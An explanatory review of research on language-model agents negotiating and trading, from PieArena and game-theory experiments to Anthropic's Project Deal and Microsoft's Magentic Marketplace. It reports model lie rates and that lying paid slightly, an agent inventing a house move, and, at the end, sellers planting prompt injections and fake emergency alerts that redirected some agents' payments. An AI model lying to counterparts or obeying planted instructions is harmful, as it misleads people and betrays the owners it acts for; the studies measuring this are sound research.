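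Hire Talent is a fairer test because the researchers assigned its roles at random. After specific coaching on trading one term against another, students negotiated a job offer with GPT-5 as a take-home assignment. GPT-5 always had the scaffold. In the balanced sample of 40 sessions, the students took 53.8% of the gain and GPT-5 took 46.2%. This difference could easily be due to chance, and 40 sessions are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either side.

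GPT-5 was competitive with trained Yale MBA students. It won on price in a role that may have favoured it, but did not win when the roles were balanced. These results support a weaker claim than the one in the researchers' announcement on the forum LessWrong, *PieArena: Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs*, which describes agents that "outperform trained Yale MBAs in negotiation". Stronger models have appeared since, so the students' slight lead in Hire Talent is weak evidence of how people would do against the best models today.

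### Deception, arithmetic and following instructions

Zhu and colleagues also studied how the models negotiated with one another without the scaffold. They used a language model to label which statements were lies, and checked its labels against those of other models and people. Arithmetic accuracy measures how often a model correctly calculated its own payoff from a contract with several terms. The last column shows how often it recorded the final deal in the required format.

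| Model | Rank | Lie rate | Correct arithmetic | Valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 22.6% | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Grok 3 | 5 | 16.1% | 15.3% | 100% |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 11.3% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 39.9% | 94.6% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 32.9% | 5.4% | 98.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 31.7% | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 13 | 22.6% | 44.8% | 78.1% |

Lying was associated with slightly better results. In the cases with several terms, always lying to a counterpart who never lies corresponds to about 3 more percentage points of the joint gain. This fits the experiments in which dishonest bargainers gained little from what they said. Several models lied far more when they negotiated only a price. The lie rate of o4-mini rose from 6% to 47%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 23% to 50%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price negotiations encourage uncheckable claims about costs,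 deadlines and rival quotes.

Reasoning before answering is a likelier cause of the large differences in arithmetic than the models' generation, which is the paper's explanation. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini in the same week of 2025, but GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 5% and o4-mini 96%. Grok 3 and its smaller reasoning version, Grok 3 Mini, also appeared together, with accuracies of 15% and 81%. The scaffold made some models less accurate, probably by giving them more text to keep track of. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80% to 57%.

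Models could do well despite poor arithmetic, as Grok 3 did by finishing fifth. A model can recognise that a higher salary is better without adding up the whole contract, but it needs that total to judge reliably whether a complicated package beats its outside option. Three of the models with the weakest arithmetic, Grok 3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted terms worse than their outside option in 2% to 3% of cases.

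The Claude models' output was often invalid, mostly because they did not follow instructions. They often added reflections or explanations after an otherwise correct contract, which made it unreadable to the software. Claude Opus 4.5 produced valid output in 55% of the negotiations with several terms and 94% of those over a single price. The bargaining may have been good even where an automated system could not have used the result.

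### Fifteen thousand negotiations without people

On 5 December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* publicised a Yale comparison of five leading models without naming the study or the models. The comparison is almost certainly the April 2026 study by Bergemann and colleagues, which also comes from Yale and covers the same numbers of models and negotiations. That study is separate from PieArena and included no human negotiators.

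In that study, a buyer and a seller haggle over an item from Craigslist or Amazon for up to ten rounds, and the seller posts the first price. Binding offers go through a separate channel from messages, so a price mentioned in conversation is never mistaken for an offer. All 25 buyer-seller pairings negotiated over the same 600 items, 400 of which allowed a deal that benefited both sides. The table covers only these 400 and counts failed talks as zero in the second and fourth columns.

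| Model | Buyer's share per deal | Buyer's share, all talks | Seller's share per deal | Seller's share, all talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

OpenAI's o3 came first as both seller and buyer. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up an average of 55% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other seller. With a cost of $100, it would open at $304 and still be asking about $141 after two such concessions. Conceding fast did it little harm because it had started so high. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model.

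Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, in which a seller lowers its price step by step to find out how much each buyer will pay. The pattern fits that interpretation, but all five models had received written advice to open aggressively and concede gradually, so the ranking may partly reflect how well each model followed the advice.

The most worrying result involves the 200 items for which no price was acceptable to both sides. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own cost in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Averaged over all sellers, the rate was 5% with o3 as the buyer and at most 0.4% with any other buyer. When o3 sold to itself, it never sold below cost. The prompt required sellers to check every deal against their limit, so o3's bargaining evidently pushed weaker models into mistakes they rarely made otherwise.

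The study used models from 2024 and 2025, although its publicity presents it as an answer to which AI system comes out ahead. By December 2026, the models' developers had released stronger ones.

### How unfamiliar the settings were

The business-school cases are new only in their details. Negotiation courses have long used job offers that combine salary, start date and location, and textbooks explain how to trade one term against another. A model trained on this material can look for such trades, although it can't have memorised the private payoffs in an adapted case. The students had studied the same methods, so PieArena compares two trained parties and doesn't test how either handles an unfamiliar kind of negotiation. Zhu and colleagues have also published their dataset, which makes the cases less suitable for testing future models.

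The chip game is less familiar. Qian and colleagues describe its exact rules as new, and players can't use the usual phrases of haggling because they can't talk. But economists have given participants artificial private values in trading experiments since at least the 1970s, and the prompt explained what makes a trade profitable. GPT-4o's results are therefore good evidence that it could apply general knowledge of trade to new rules, but weaker evidence that it could work out a strategy by itself.

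Neither study can show how much unfamiliarity worsens a model's bargaining, because neither includes a familiar version of the same game. Qian and colleagues could test this by presenting the chips as ordinary goods in a market and keeping the values, turns and acceptance rule unchanged. If GPT-4o then made more demanding offers, its caution in the chip game would be partly due to the unfamiliar setting. If its offers stayed the same, the caution would be a general tendency in its bargaining.

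## Changed protocols, changed information and newly generated games

A model given new rules can fail by breaking them, for example by accepting an offer that no longer stands, or by obeying them without seeing what they imply, such as the power of whoever makes the last offer. Success can also mislead, because the model may have recognised a familiar game under new names and remembered how to play it. Results from the chip-trading game could not be used to distinguish these possibilities. Several experiments from 2026 come closer to distinguishing them by writing the protocol out formally, changing only what the parties know, or generating rules that no model can have read.

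### A formal trade and a sealed auction

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tests two modest open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, on tasks with a known best result. In one task, two agents divide 100 units each of issues A and B. One agent values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. If the first agent takes *a* units of A and *b* units of B, their joint total is

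joint total = 300 + *a* − *b*

An even split therefore gives 300 points, and the best trade gives 400.

The agents negotiated in three ways. In the first, agents talked freely. In the second, they had to follow a formal protocol in which every message is an offer, an acceptance or an exit in a fixed format. In the third, a program also checked each message and returned any that broke the rules. The table shows the average joint total in completed deals, as a share of the maximum.

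| Model | Free conversation | Formal protocol | Protocol with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

An even split scores 75%, so Llama 3.1 gained almost nothing from trading one issue against the other. Llama 4 Scout did better under the protocol, but its 83.5% is only about a third of the way from an even split to the best trade. These conversions are approximate because the values varied between negotiations.

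Following the rules was much easier for the models. Every negotiation under the formal protocol ended in a deal, compared with 90% and 93% of the free conversations. Some of the failures were probably recorded in error. Two of the three failed Llama 3.1 conversations had reached an agreement that the software missed, in one case because the model wrote "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms.

The checker made Llama 3.1's results much less variable. The paper reports the same benefit for Llama 4 Scout, but with 30 negotiations per condition, that change was small enough that it could be due to chance. Such a checker can stop an illegal offer but cannot suggest a better legal one.

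The other main task is an auction in which three bidders value an item at 40, 65 and 90. Each submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best policy because the bid decides who wins, not what the winner pays. If the others bid truthfully, the bidder who values the item at 90 pays 65 whether it bids 75 or 100. If it bids 60, it loses the item and misses a gain of 25.

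The right bidder won all 30 auctions with each model. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1's was 90 only once and otherwise ranged from 75 to 100. The paper presents this as its most striking result, since the same rules produced truthful bids from one model and not the other. But Llama 3.1's errors cost it nothing, because every bid was above 65. Llama 4 Scout may not have understood the rule either, since a model would also bid 90 if it simply reported its value or repeated the textbook advice for this well-known auction. If winners had to pay their own bid, bidding 90 would earn nothing, and the two models' understanding would be easier to compare.

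In a third task, three agents had to agree on who would do each of five jobs, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. The researchers kept no transcripts, so the cause could be the strict message format or the difficulty of getting three agents to agree on the same plan. Overall, the study is good evidence that small models can follow a formal protocol, but weak evidence that they can reason from one.

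### A contract that loses value with every round

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* sets a harder problem, in which a buyer and seller negotiate a contract over quantity and payment but only the buyer knows the level of demand. The seller makes goods for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells them for $60. Demand averages either 80 units or 40. An unsold unit and a missed sale each cost $30, so the best order equals average demand. The total gain is then about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low.

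The parties take turns making offers for up to ten rounds. With each extra round, a party with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps 90% of its profit, and one with a factor of 0.4 keeps 40%. Both parties know both factors.

Theory predicts quick agreement because each party can work out what waiting would bring. A buyer that moves first can make an offer that suits its demand and that the seller accepts at once. If the seller moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts its offer, while a low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counter-offer that ends the talks in the second round. The predicted average across the experiment is 1.25 rounds.

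Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with copies of themselves. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average. The table compares three tiers of model with the equilibrium.

| Negotiators | Rounds | Gain before delay | Gain after delay | Deals at a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
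| Older models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

The last column measures rule-following, because the instructions required both parties to reject any contract with a negative profit. Almost all the breaches came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models that do not reason at length before answering. Some breaches were probably calculation errors. In about four-fifths of the loss-making deals, a buyer paid more than it could expect to earn, and to calculate its expected earnings it had to estimate sales under uncertain demand.

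The flagship models obeyed the rule and chose nearly perfect quantities, but they did not work out the timing. Their split of the gain shifted with patience in the right direction, but only about two-fifths as far as theory predicts. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, the buyer should have received about 91% of the gain, but model buyers received 71%. When the seller was the patient one, the buyer should have received 13% but got 40%.

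The models' own habits seem to have influenced how they divided the gain. Averaged over all settings, the buyer took 91% of the gain when Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself and 38% when GPT-5.2 did. Both models played under the same rules and payoffs, so at most one of them can have worked out its share from those.

Agreeing later than the equilibrium predicts isn't always a mistake, because the equilibrium assumes a perfectly rational counterpart. As a seller facing GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did with the roles reversed, and earned $931 instead of $680. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra delay reduces a deal's value by only about 4%. Delay is harder to justify between two copies of the same model. Two copies of Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds to agree, and only 51% of the possible gain was left by then. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason made it agree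 sooner without changing the split, so some of the delay probably came from reasoning too little.

### How full information can stop a trade

Erdogan and colleagues kept the rules fixed and changed only what the parties knew about one another. Each of ten models played against copies of itself in an auction, an exchange of goods and price bargaining. With coarse disclosure, the parties saw rankings, such as which buyer valued the item most, except in price bargaining, where they saw only whether a profitable deal existed. With full disclosure, they saw everyone's exact values and costs.

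The auction has three buyers and three sellers, each trading one unit. Each names a single price, all at the same time. Software matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. As in the grocery sales, a pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. The auction stops at the first pair whose bid is too low.

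Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 30. Without exact information, each may worry about missing a profitable trade. If the buyer bids 70 and the seller asks 40, they trade at 55, for a combined gain of 50. With full information, the buyer sees that the seller could accept much less and bids 45, while the seller sees that the buyer can afford more and asks 65. The bid is now below the asking price, so they don't trade and the whole gain is lost.

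Most of the models behaved this way. The table shows the total gain as a share of the maximum.

| Setting | Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
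| Exchange of goods | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Exchange of goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

Full disclosure lowered the auction total for nine of the ten models. Sellers of every model asked for more above their cost, and buyers of nine models bid further below their value, so more profitable pairs failed to trade. The matching itself was nearly optimal, since the pairs would have produced over 99% of the possible gain if every profitable pair had traded. The total fell most in markets where even the least profitable worthwhile trade offered a large gain. Where that gain was small, exact information led several models to complete more trades, presumably because it showed how little room there was to bargain.

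Asking for more can be rational, since many splits can be an equilibrium here, as in the grocery sales. But meeting halfway would have been an easy solution for two copies of the same model that both had the numbers. The models treated the information as leverage and apparently gave too little weight to the other side having it too.

When only one side of the auction had exact values, that side got a larger share with all four models tested. In the grocery sales, the informed side had done worse. The number of rounds may explain the difference. An uninformed grocery buyer could open with a very low bid and raise it later, whereas a very low bid in a single-round auction loses the trade.

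### Claiming a larger part of a smaller gain

In the exchange of goods, full information can reduce the total gain even when the negotiators reach a deal. Suppose Ann has four X, which she values at 45 each, and Ben has four Y, which he values at 5 each. Ann values each Y at 55, and Ben values each X at 95. If they swap everything, Ann gains 40 and Ben gains 360, for a total of 400.

If Ann knows only that Ben prefers X, she can tell that an equal swap would benefit them both, but not how much more she could demand. If she knows his exact values, she can offer two X for all four Y. She then gains 130 and Ben gains 170. Ben is still better off than without a deal, but their combined gain has fallen to 300.

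GPT-6 Sol made more counter-offers of this kind under full disclosure. In markets where the second player had more room to make them, that player's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum and the first player's fell by 22, so the second player used the information successfully. The lower combined gain is poor evidence of bad reasoning, because agents were instructed to maximise their own gain and to calculate the counterpart's gain to predict acceptance.

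Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna found better trades with exact values, and this gain outweighed the effect of any harder bargaining. The same was true of nearly all the models with ten goods instead of two. GPT-5.1's total rose from 63.8% with coarse disclosure to 80.4% with full disclosure, because rankings don't reliably identify good trades among so many combinations.

Who receives the information also matters. In a smaller experiment with four models, a neutral mediator proposed a trade that both parties could accept or reject. When the mediator had exact values, its proposals produced almost the maximum total, although the same information had lowered the total when the parties negotiated directly in the same markets.

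In the price talks, the scoring can make good strategic reasoning look like a failure, because only an even split gets full marks. When up to six messages were allowed, full disclosure cut Grok 4.7's score from 71 to 17 out of 100. But the party that starts also makes the last offer, because it sends the first, third and fifth messages and the sixth can only accept or reject. There is no penalty for delay, so a starter that knows both limits can wait and then ask for nearly everything.

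Grok 4.7 came close to this. Its sellers took 98.7% of the gain when they started and 17.4% when the buyer did. Other models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, moved towards even splits as the talks became longer, although the extra messages did not change who made the last offer. An even split may be sensible if the counterpart might reject anything else. Still, Grok 4.7's play best matched the consequences of the rules, even though it had one of the worst scores.

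GPT-5.1 fell in between. It reached the last possible offer in 17 of 30 fully informed talks, compared with 5 of 30 under coarse disclosure. In 13 of those 17, it asked for more in that offer than it had before. The models ran at low reasoning effort, so these results probably understate how well they could plan.

### Card games with new rulebooks

Most of the remaining studies are not about negotiation. Their players cannot talk, and in many of the games one side's gain is the other's loss, so the results provide little evidence of whether a model can find a trade that suits both sides or resist a persuasive counterpart. They can show whether a model works out what to do from rules it has never seen, which a negotiator under a new protocol also has to do.

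In one of the 50 betting games that Shadarevian and colleagues generated for their tournament, the deck has eight cards and each player holds three. The players bet, and may then peek at an opponent's card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. Later they each draw a card, and under some conditions they may swap one. The final score is the sum of the cards' ranks, with a bonus for a pair of jacks and a penalty for each king. A player who knows poker will recognise the bluffing, but cannot use ordinary poker strategy to work out how much the peek is worth or when to keep a king.

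Ten models played 27 of the games against a calculated equilibrium strategy. The five strongest broke even, while the three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose a move with no expected loss 99.1% of the time, which is strong evidence of reasoning from new rules.

The evidence is thinner for complicated games, because only two of the 16 hardest games were small enough to include. The strongest models' share of such moves fell from 98% in the easiest third of the games to 93% in the hardest third, while the weakest models' share fell from 89% to 69%. In the tournament, the gap between the best and worst models was also widest in games where a move's value depended heavily on what happened later in the deal.

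Shadarevian and colleagues then replaced the opponent with fixed programs and gave some models a written description of every move the program would make. They scored replies on five games from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best).

| Model | Program hidden | Program described |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 reflect luck in the cards. The two stronger models used the description to respond almost perfectly, while Llama 3.3 70B could not use it at all. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-5 had gained much less from the equations behind the opponent's offers. But a described program left only the cards uncertain, whereas in TERMS-Bench the model still had to infer the seller's reservation value and temperament from the offers. Each card match also lasted a single deal, so the models could not learn about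 a hidden opponent over time.

### Tic-tac-toe as a river crossing

Changing a game's wording does not make it a new game, so GPT-4's success in the six-party talks after the parties were renamed could reflect either reasoning or recognition. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tried to separate the two by rewriting tic-tac-toe so that every position and possible move still had an exact equivalent.

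In one version of tic-tac-toe, the players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The game is equivalent because the numbers fit into a three-by-three grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A less familiar version adds 5 to each number, so the winning total is 30. Another describes players who try to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

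The table shows how often each model chose a best move against a perfect opponent. The figures in brackets show how often a summary of the model's reasoning mentioned tic-tac-toe by name.

| Model | Ordinary game | Numbers adding to 15 | Numbers adding to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% (99%) | 100% (83%) | 100% (98%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 100% (58%) | 99.5% (44%) | 99% (71%) |
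| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96% | 99% (92%) | 99% (26%) | 70% (19%) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 95% | 100% (100%) | 99% (63%) | 72% (44%) |
| GPT-5 nano | 88% | 89% (93%) | 79% (42%) | 84% (48%) |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's results provide the best evidence against simple recall. When the total changed from 15 to 30, the model named tic-tac-toe far less often but played just as well. With the river story, it then played much worse, although its recognition rate barely changed. It may have had difficulty translating the story into a usable form.

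A model can recognise a game without naming it, so the figures in brackets are minimums. A better test would compare moves where the model named the game with moves where it didn't, within the same version. Recognising tic-tac-toe in a story about jumping across a river also takes some reasoning.

Rada and Lisý conclude that performance is largely unaffected by the wording. That fits the strongest models but not Flash Lite or Qwen, which each lost more than 20 percentage points on the river story. Even GPT-5.4 used more tokens on the river story, about 3,600 per move compared with 800 for the ordinary game. In a negotiation with a short time limit, it might play worse as a result.

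Models can play badly even when the rules are familiar. Rada and Lisý also had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play ordinary Connect Four against a search program that simulates 5,000 continuations before each move. Each model lost all ten of its games, making about ten moves per game on average. The models presumably know the rules and the usual advice, so their weakness is likely in looking ahead. Newer models may do better.

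### Finding a hidden rule and then sharing the work

All the games so far came with their rules written out. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead hides some of the rules and lets agents discover them by trial and error. Five agents share a small grid world for five trials of up to 400 steps, and the hidden rules stay the same throughout. Each agent scores only for the apples it eats. Agents can see others nearby but cannot send messages.

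In one world, apples grow only while a river is clean enough. Cleaning it requires tools, which an agent makes by picking up two parts in the right order. Of the 16 possible orders, seven produce a working tool, and each tool works only on certain waste. There are more than 57 million ways to assign the tools to these orders, so an agent has to experiment.

Agents learned nearly all of their tool recipes in the first two trials. The software recorded the result of every attempt for them, so this is better evidence that they experimented sensibly than that they remembered well. Most models also earned more in the second trial than in the first.

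In most same-model teams, agents then started leaving the work to others, and fewer of them cleaned as the trials went on. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." That was a reasonable conclusion for a single agent, but it fails when several copies reach it together. Teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and two open models cleaned less in later trials and earned less. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its cleaning and earnings high.

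In the other world, agents pick apples whose value depends on colour and ripeness. They aren't told how much each kind pays or how its ripeness affects regrowth. The instructions do explain the most important rule, that a patch picked bare will produce nothing more. Every team still stripped the orchard before the trial ended, so ignorance of that rule can't explain the failure. Claude Opus 5.5 made its orchard last longest, but from the third trial on, its agents mostly concluded that saving apples only left them for rivals.

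Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. In the river world, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two others nearly stopped, and it earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. In the orchard, it abandoned restraint, ate quickly and earned about as much as the others. This was probably the best reply to four agents that were already eating quickly, so the result is an example of adapting to opponents as well as of group failure. Each model played only three random versions of each world, so small differences mean little.

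People often solve this kind of problem by negotiating, for example by agreeing to take turns cleaning or to limit how much each person picks. The agents had no way to propose such a deal, so the experiment did not test whether they would reach one or keep to it.

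## Markets in which agents trade for people

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, opened a market where agents traded real belongings on behalf of real people. The market had almost no rules about how agents could talk or propose deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the results.

### A classified market without a protocol

Sixty-nine employees from the company's San Francisco office took part. Claude interviewed each for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their answers became their agents' instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, and its owner later received a gift card for that amount, plus what the agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

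The market was a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software called on agents at random, and each could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents haggled without a set protocol and couldn't consult their owners once trading began. They listed more than 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The owners then met to exchange the goods.

This is good evidence that models can find partners, bargain and settle in ordinary language without a protocol. But the rules, though loose, were familiar. People very often trade online by posting a classified advertisement and then haggling, so the models could fill the gaps with behavior they had already learned.

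### Better prices from a stronger model

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants did not know about the different models or which market was real.

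The table shows Anthropic's estimates of the difference Opus made. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the two models were equally good.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 5.7% |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 3.0% |
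| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 1.5% |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 37.8% |

The price differences are sizeable given that the average item sold for about $20 and the median item for $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle from a Haiku seller and $65 for the same bicycle from an Opus seller. In another, Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and came down to $35, while Opus asked $60 and several buyers bid the price up to $65.

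The price estimates cover only deals that happened, and the agents chose whom to deal with. As Anthropic notes, the estimates may overstate Opus's skill at haggling if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, although its owner would benefit either way. Comparing average prices is simpler but less reliable. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap more than twice the estimate for the same item, so the two groups of deals probably involved different goods.

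Two extra deals is a large advantage, because the average participant made between five and six per market. However, the all-Opus real market produced slightly fewer deals than the four-market average of about 196, so there is no sign that giving everyone a stronger agent increases trade. In the mixed markets, Opus users may have made some deals that would otherwise have gone to Haiku users.

### Instructions to bargain hard

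Some owners asked for a friendly agent, and others for one that would start low and push. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the aggressive instructions. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more for their goods, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. Adjusting for asking price reduced the difference to about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more or less likely to sell an item. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than other buyers, which could also be due to chance.

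This evidence is weaker than the comparison between models because the owners chose their own instructions. An instruction to be tough is also vague. The written advice that helped GPT-5 in TERMS-Bench recommended specific moves, whereas a prompt's general style explained very little of the results in the MIT tournament. In Project Deal, the asking price was a specific instruction, and the adjustment removed its effect. The result therefore suggests that telling an agent to be aggressive achieves little, but owners may still be able to influence the price.

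### What the owners noticed

After trading ended, the participants saw the results of all four markets and ranked them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku.

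Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. The ranking only weakly supports this, because a standard test would have detected a difference only if at least 20 of the 28 people had preferred Opus. An average fairness rating near 4 can also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Still, the participants saw the results side by side, and a disadvantage of a few dollars per item was not obvious to them. In an ordinary market they would see only one result, so a weak agent would be even harder to detect.

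### A made-up house move

One agent offered a free day with its owner's dog. During the long discussion that followed, another participant's agent apologised for a slow reply and invented an excuse, saying it had been busy moving into a new place, where it now had a chair that was a conversation starter. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a person chatting online instead of an agent acting for someone.

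Other agents kept to their role. One that was allowed to buy itself a small gift told the seller it was Claude and offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The invented move differs from the lies in the grocery and business-school negotiations because it gave the agent no obvious advantage and no counterpart had provoked it. It did no harm, as the owners and the dog met as planned. In a sale, however, the same habit could lead an agent to make a false statement about an item's condition or history, and the owner might have to answer for it.

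### Swapping books for someone with unknown tastes

One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. His agent had judged his taste well but had no information about his possessions. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) used a more controlled market to measure how much such gaps in knowledge matter.

Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. A Claude agent chatted with each of them for about five minutes about what they liked to read, then went to an open trading floor to find them a better book. Participants also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared each ranking with the agent's. The two agreed on the order of 61% of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, although random guessing would get about 50%.

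The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because they knew too little about their owners. Skilled bargaining can't correct this. If an agent wrongly believes that its owner prefers thrillers to biographies, better bargaining only makes it more likely to get a thriller.

Most of the earlier experiments could not reveal this problem because they gave each model its exact payoffs. An agent trading for a real person first has to find out what that person wants. A longer interview might help, and so might asking the person before closing a deal. Anthropic did not let agents ask first in Project Deal, although it says that real agents should not operate without such human involvement.

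The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the similar result in Project Deal, because the researchers themselves varied the instructions.

### Colleagues are not adversaries

These two markets provide little evidence about how agents cope with hostile counterparts. Every agent was a Claude model acting for an Anthropic employee. In Project Deal, the employees knew they would meet to hand over the goods, and one asked his agent to be nice because he would be dealing with coworkers. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

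The shared model family may also have made it easier to trade without a protocol. Claude models probably treat the same messages as firm offers, polite refusals or completed deals. A model from another company might interpret those messages differently, and a dishonest trader could exploit the ambiguity. Researchers can study these risks better in simulated markets, where they can add such traders without harming anyone.

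### The first proposal usually wins

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built one of these simulations at Microsoft. Customers' agents search for a restaurant or a building contractor, ask questions, receive priced proposals and pay for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The score is all-or-nothing:

customer's gain = value of the order (if it meets every requirement) − price

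A purchase that meets the customer's request is worth twice the average price of its items. Suppose a customer wants a meal that costs $12 on average, at a restaurant with live music. The meal is worth $24 to the customer, so paying $11 at a restaurant with music gives a gain of $13. Paying $9 at a restaurant without music gives a loss of $9, because that meal is worth nothing to the customer. An agent therefore has to check whether a restaurant meets the request before it compares prices.

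When the software showed each agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the largest possible total gain. But the agents did little comparison shopping, choosing the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time. GPT-4.1 was the least biased when hiring contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues report that the first business to reply had a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although GPT-4.1's contractor figures give only a 4.5-fold advantage.

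They call this anchoring, although the agents seem simply to have stopped looking. That can be reasonable when waiting has a downside, but the scoring didn't penalise delay.

It is less clear how much money customers lost because their agents favored the first proposal. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning. It fell by only 4.3% with GPT-4o, even though that model strongly preferred first proposals, so the bias alone can't explain the losses. The researchers suggest that some models choose badly which businesses to contact when the list is long, and then accept an early proposal from a poor match.

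### Sellers that lie or plant instructions

Bansal and colleagues also gave some businesses manipulative descriptions. Three versions used ordinary sales tricks: fake awards, invented reviews, and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Two used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the model. The milder injection told customers' agents to always choose the business that planted it. The stronger one was a fake emergency alert claiming that competitors were closed or under criminal investigation.

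Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, but Gemini was partly vulnerable to the fake emergency in the restaurant market, where the manipulative business received an average of 1.6 of three possible payments. Prompt injection often redirected every payment made by GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The small models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or reviews. Qwen3-14B rarely paid the manipulative businesses because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

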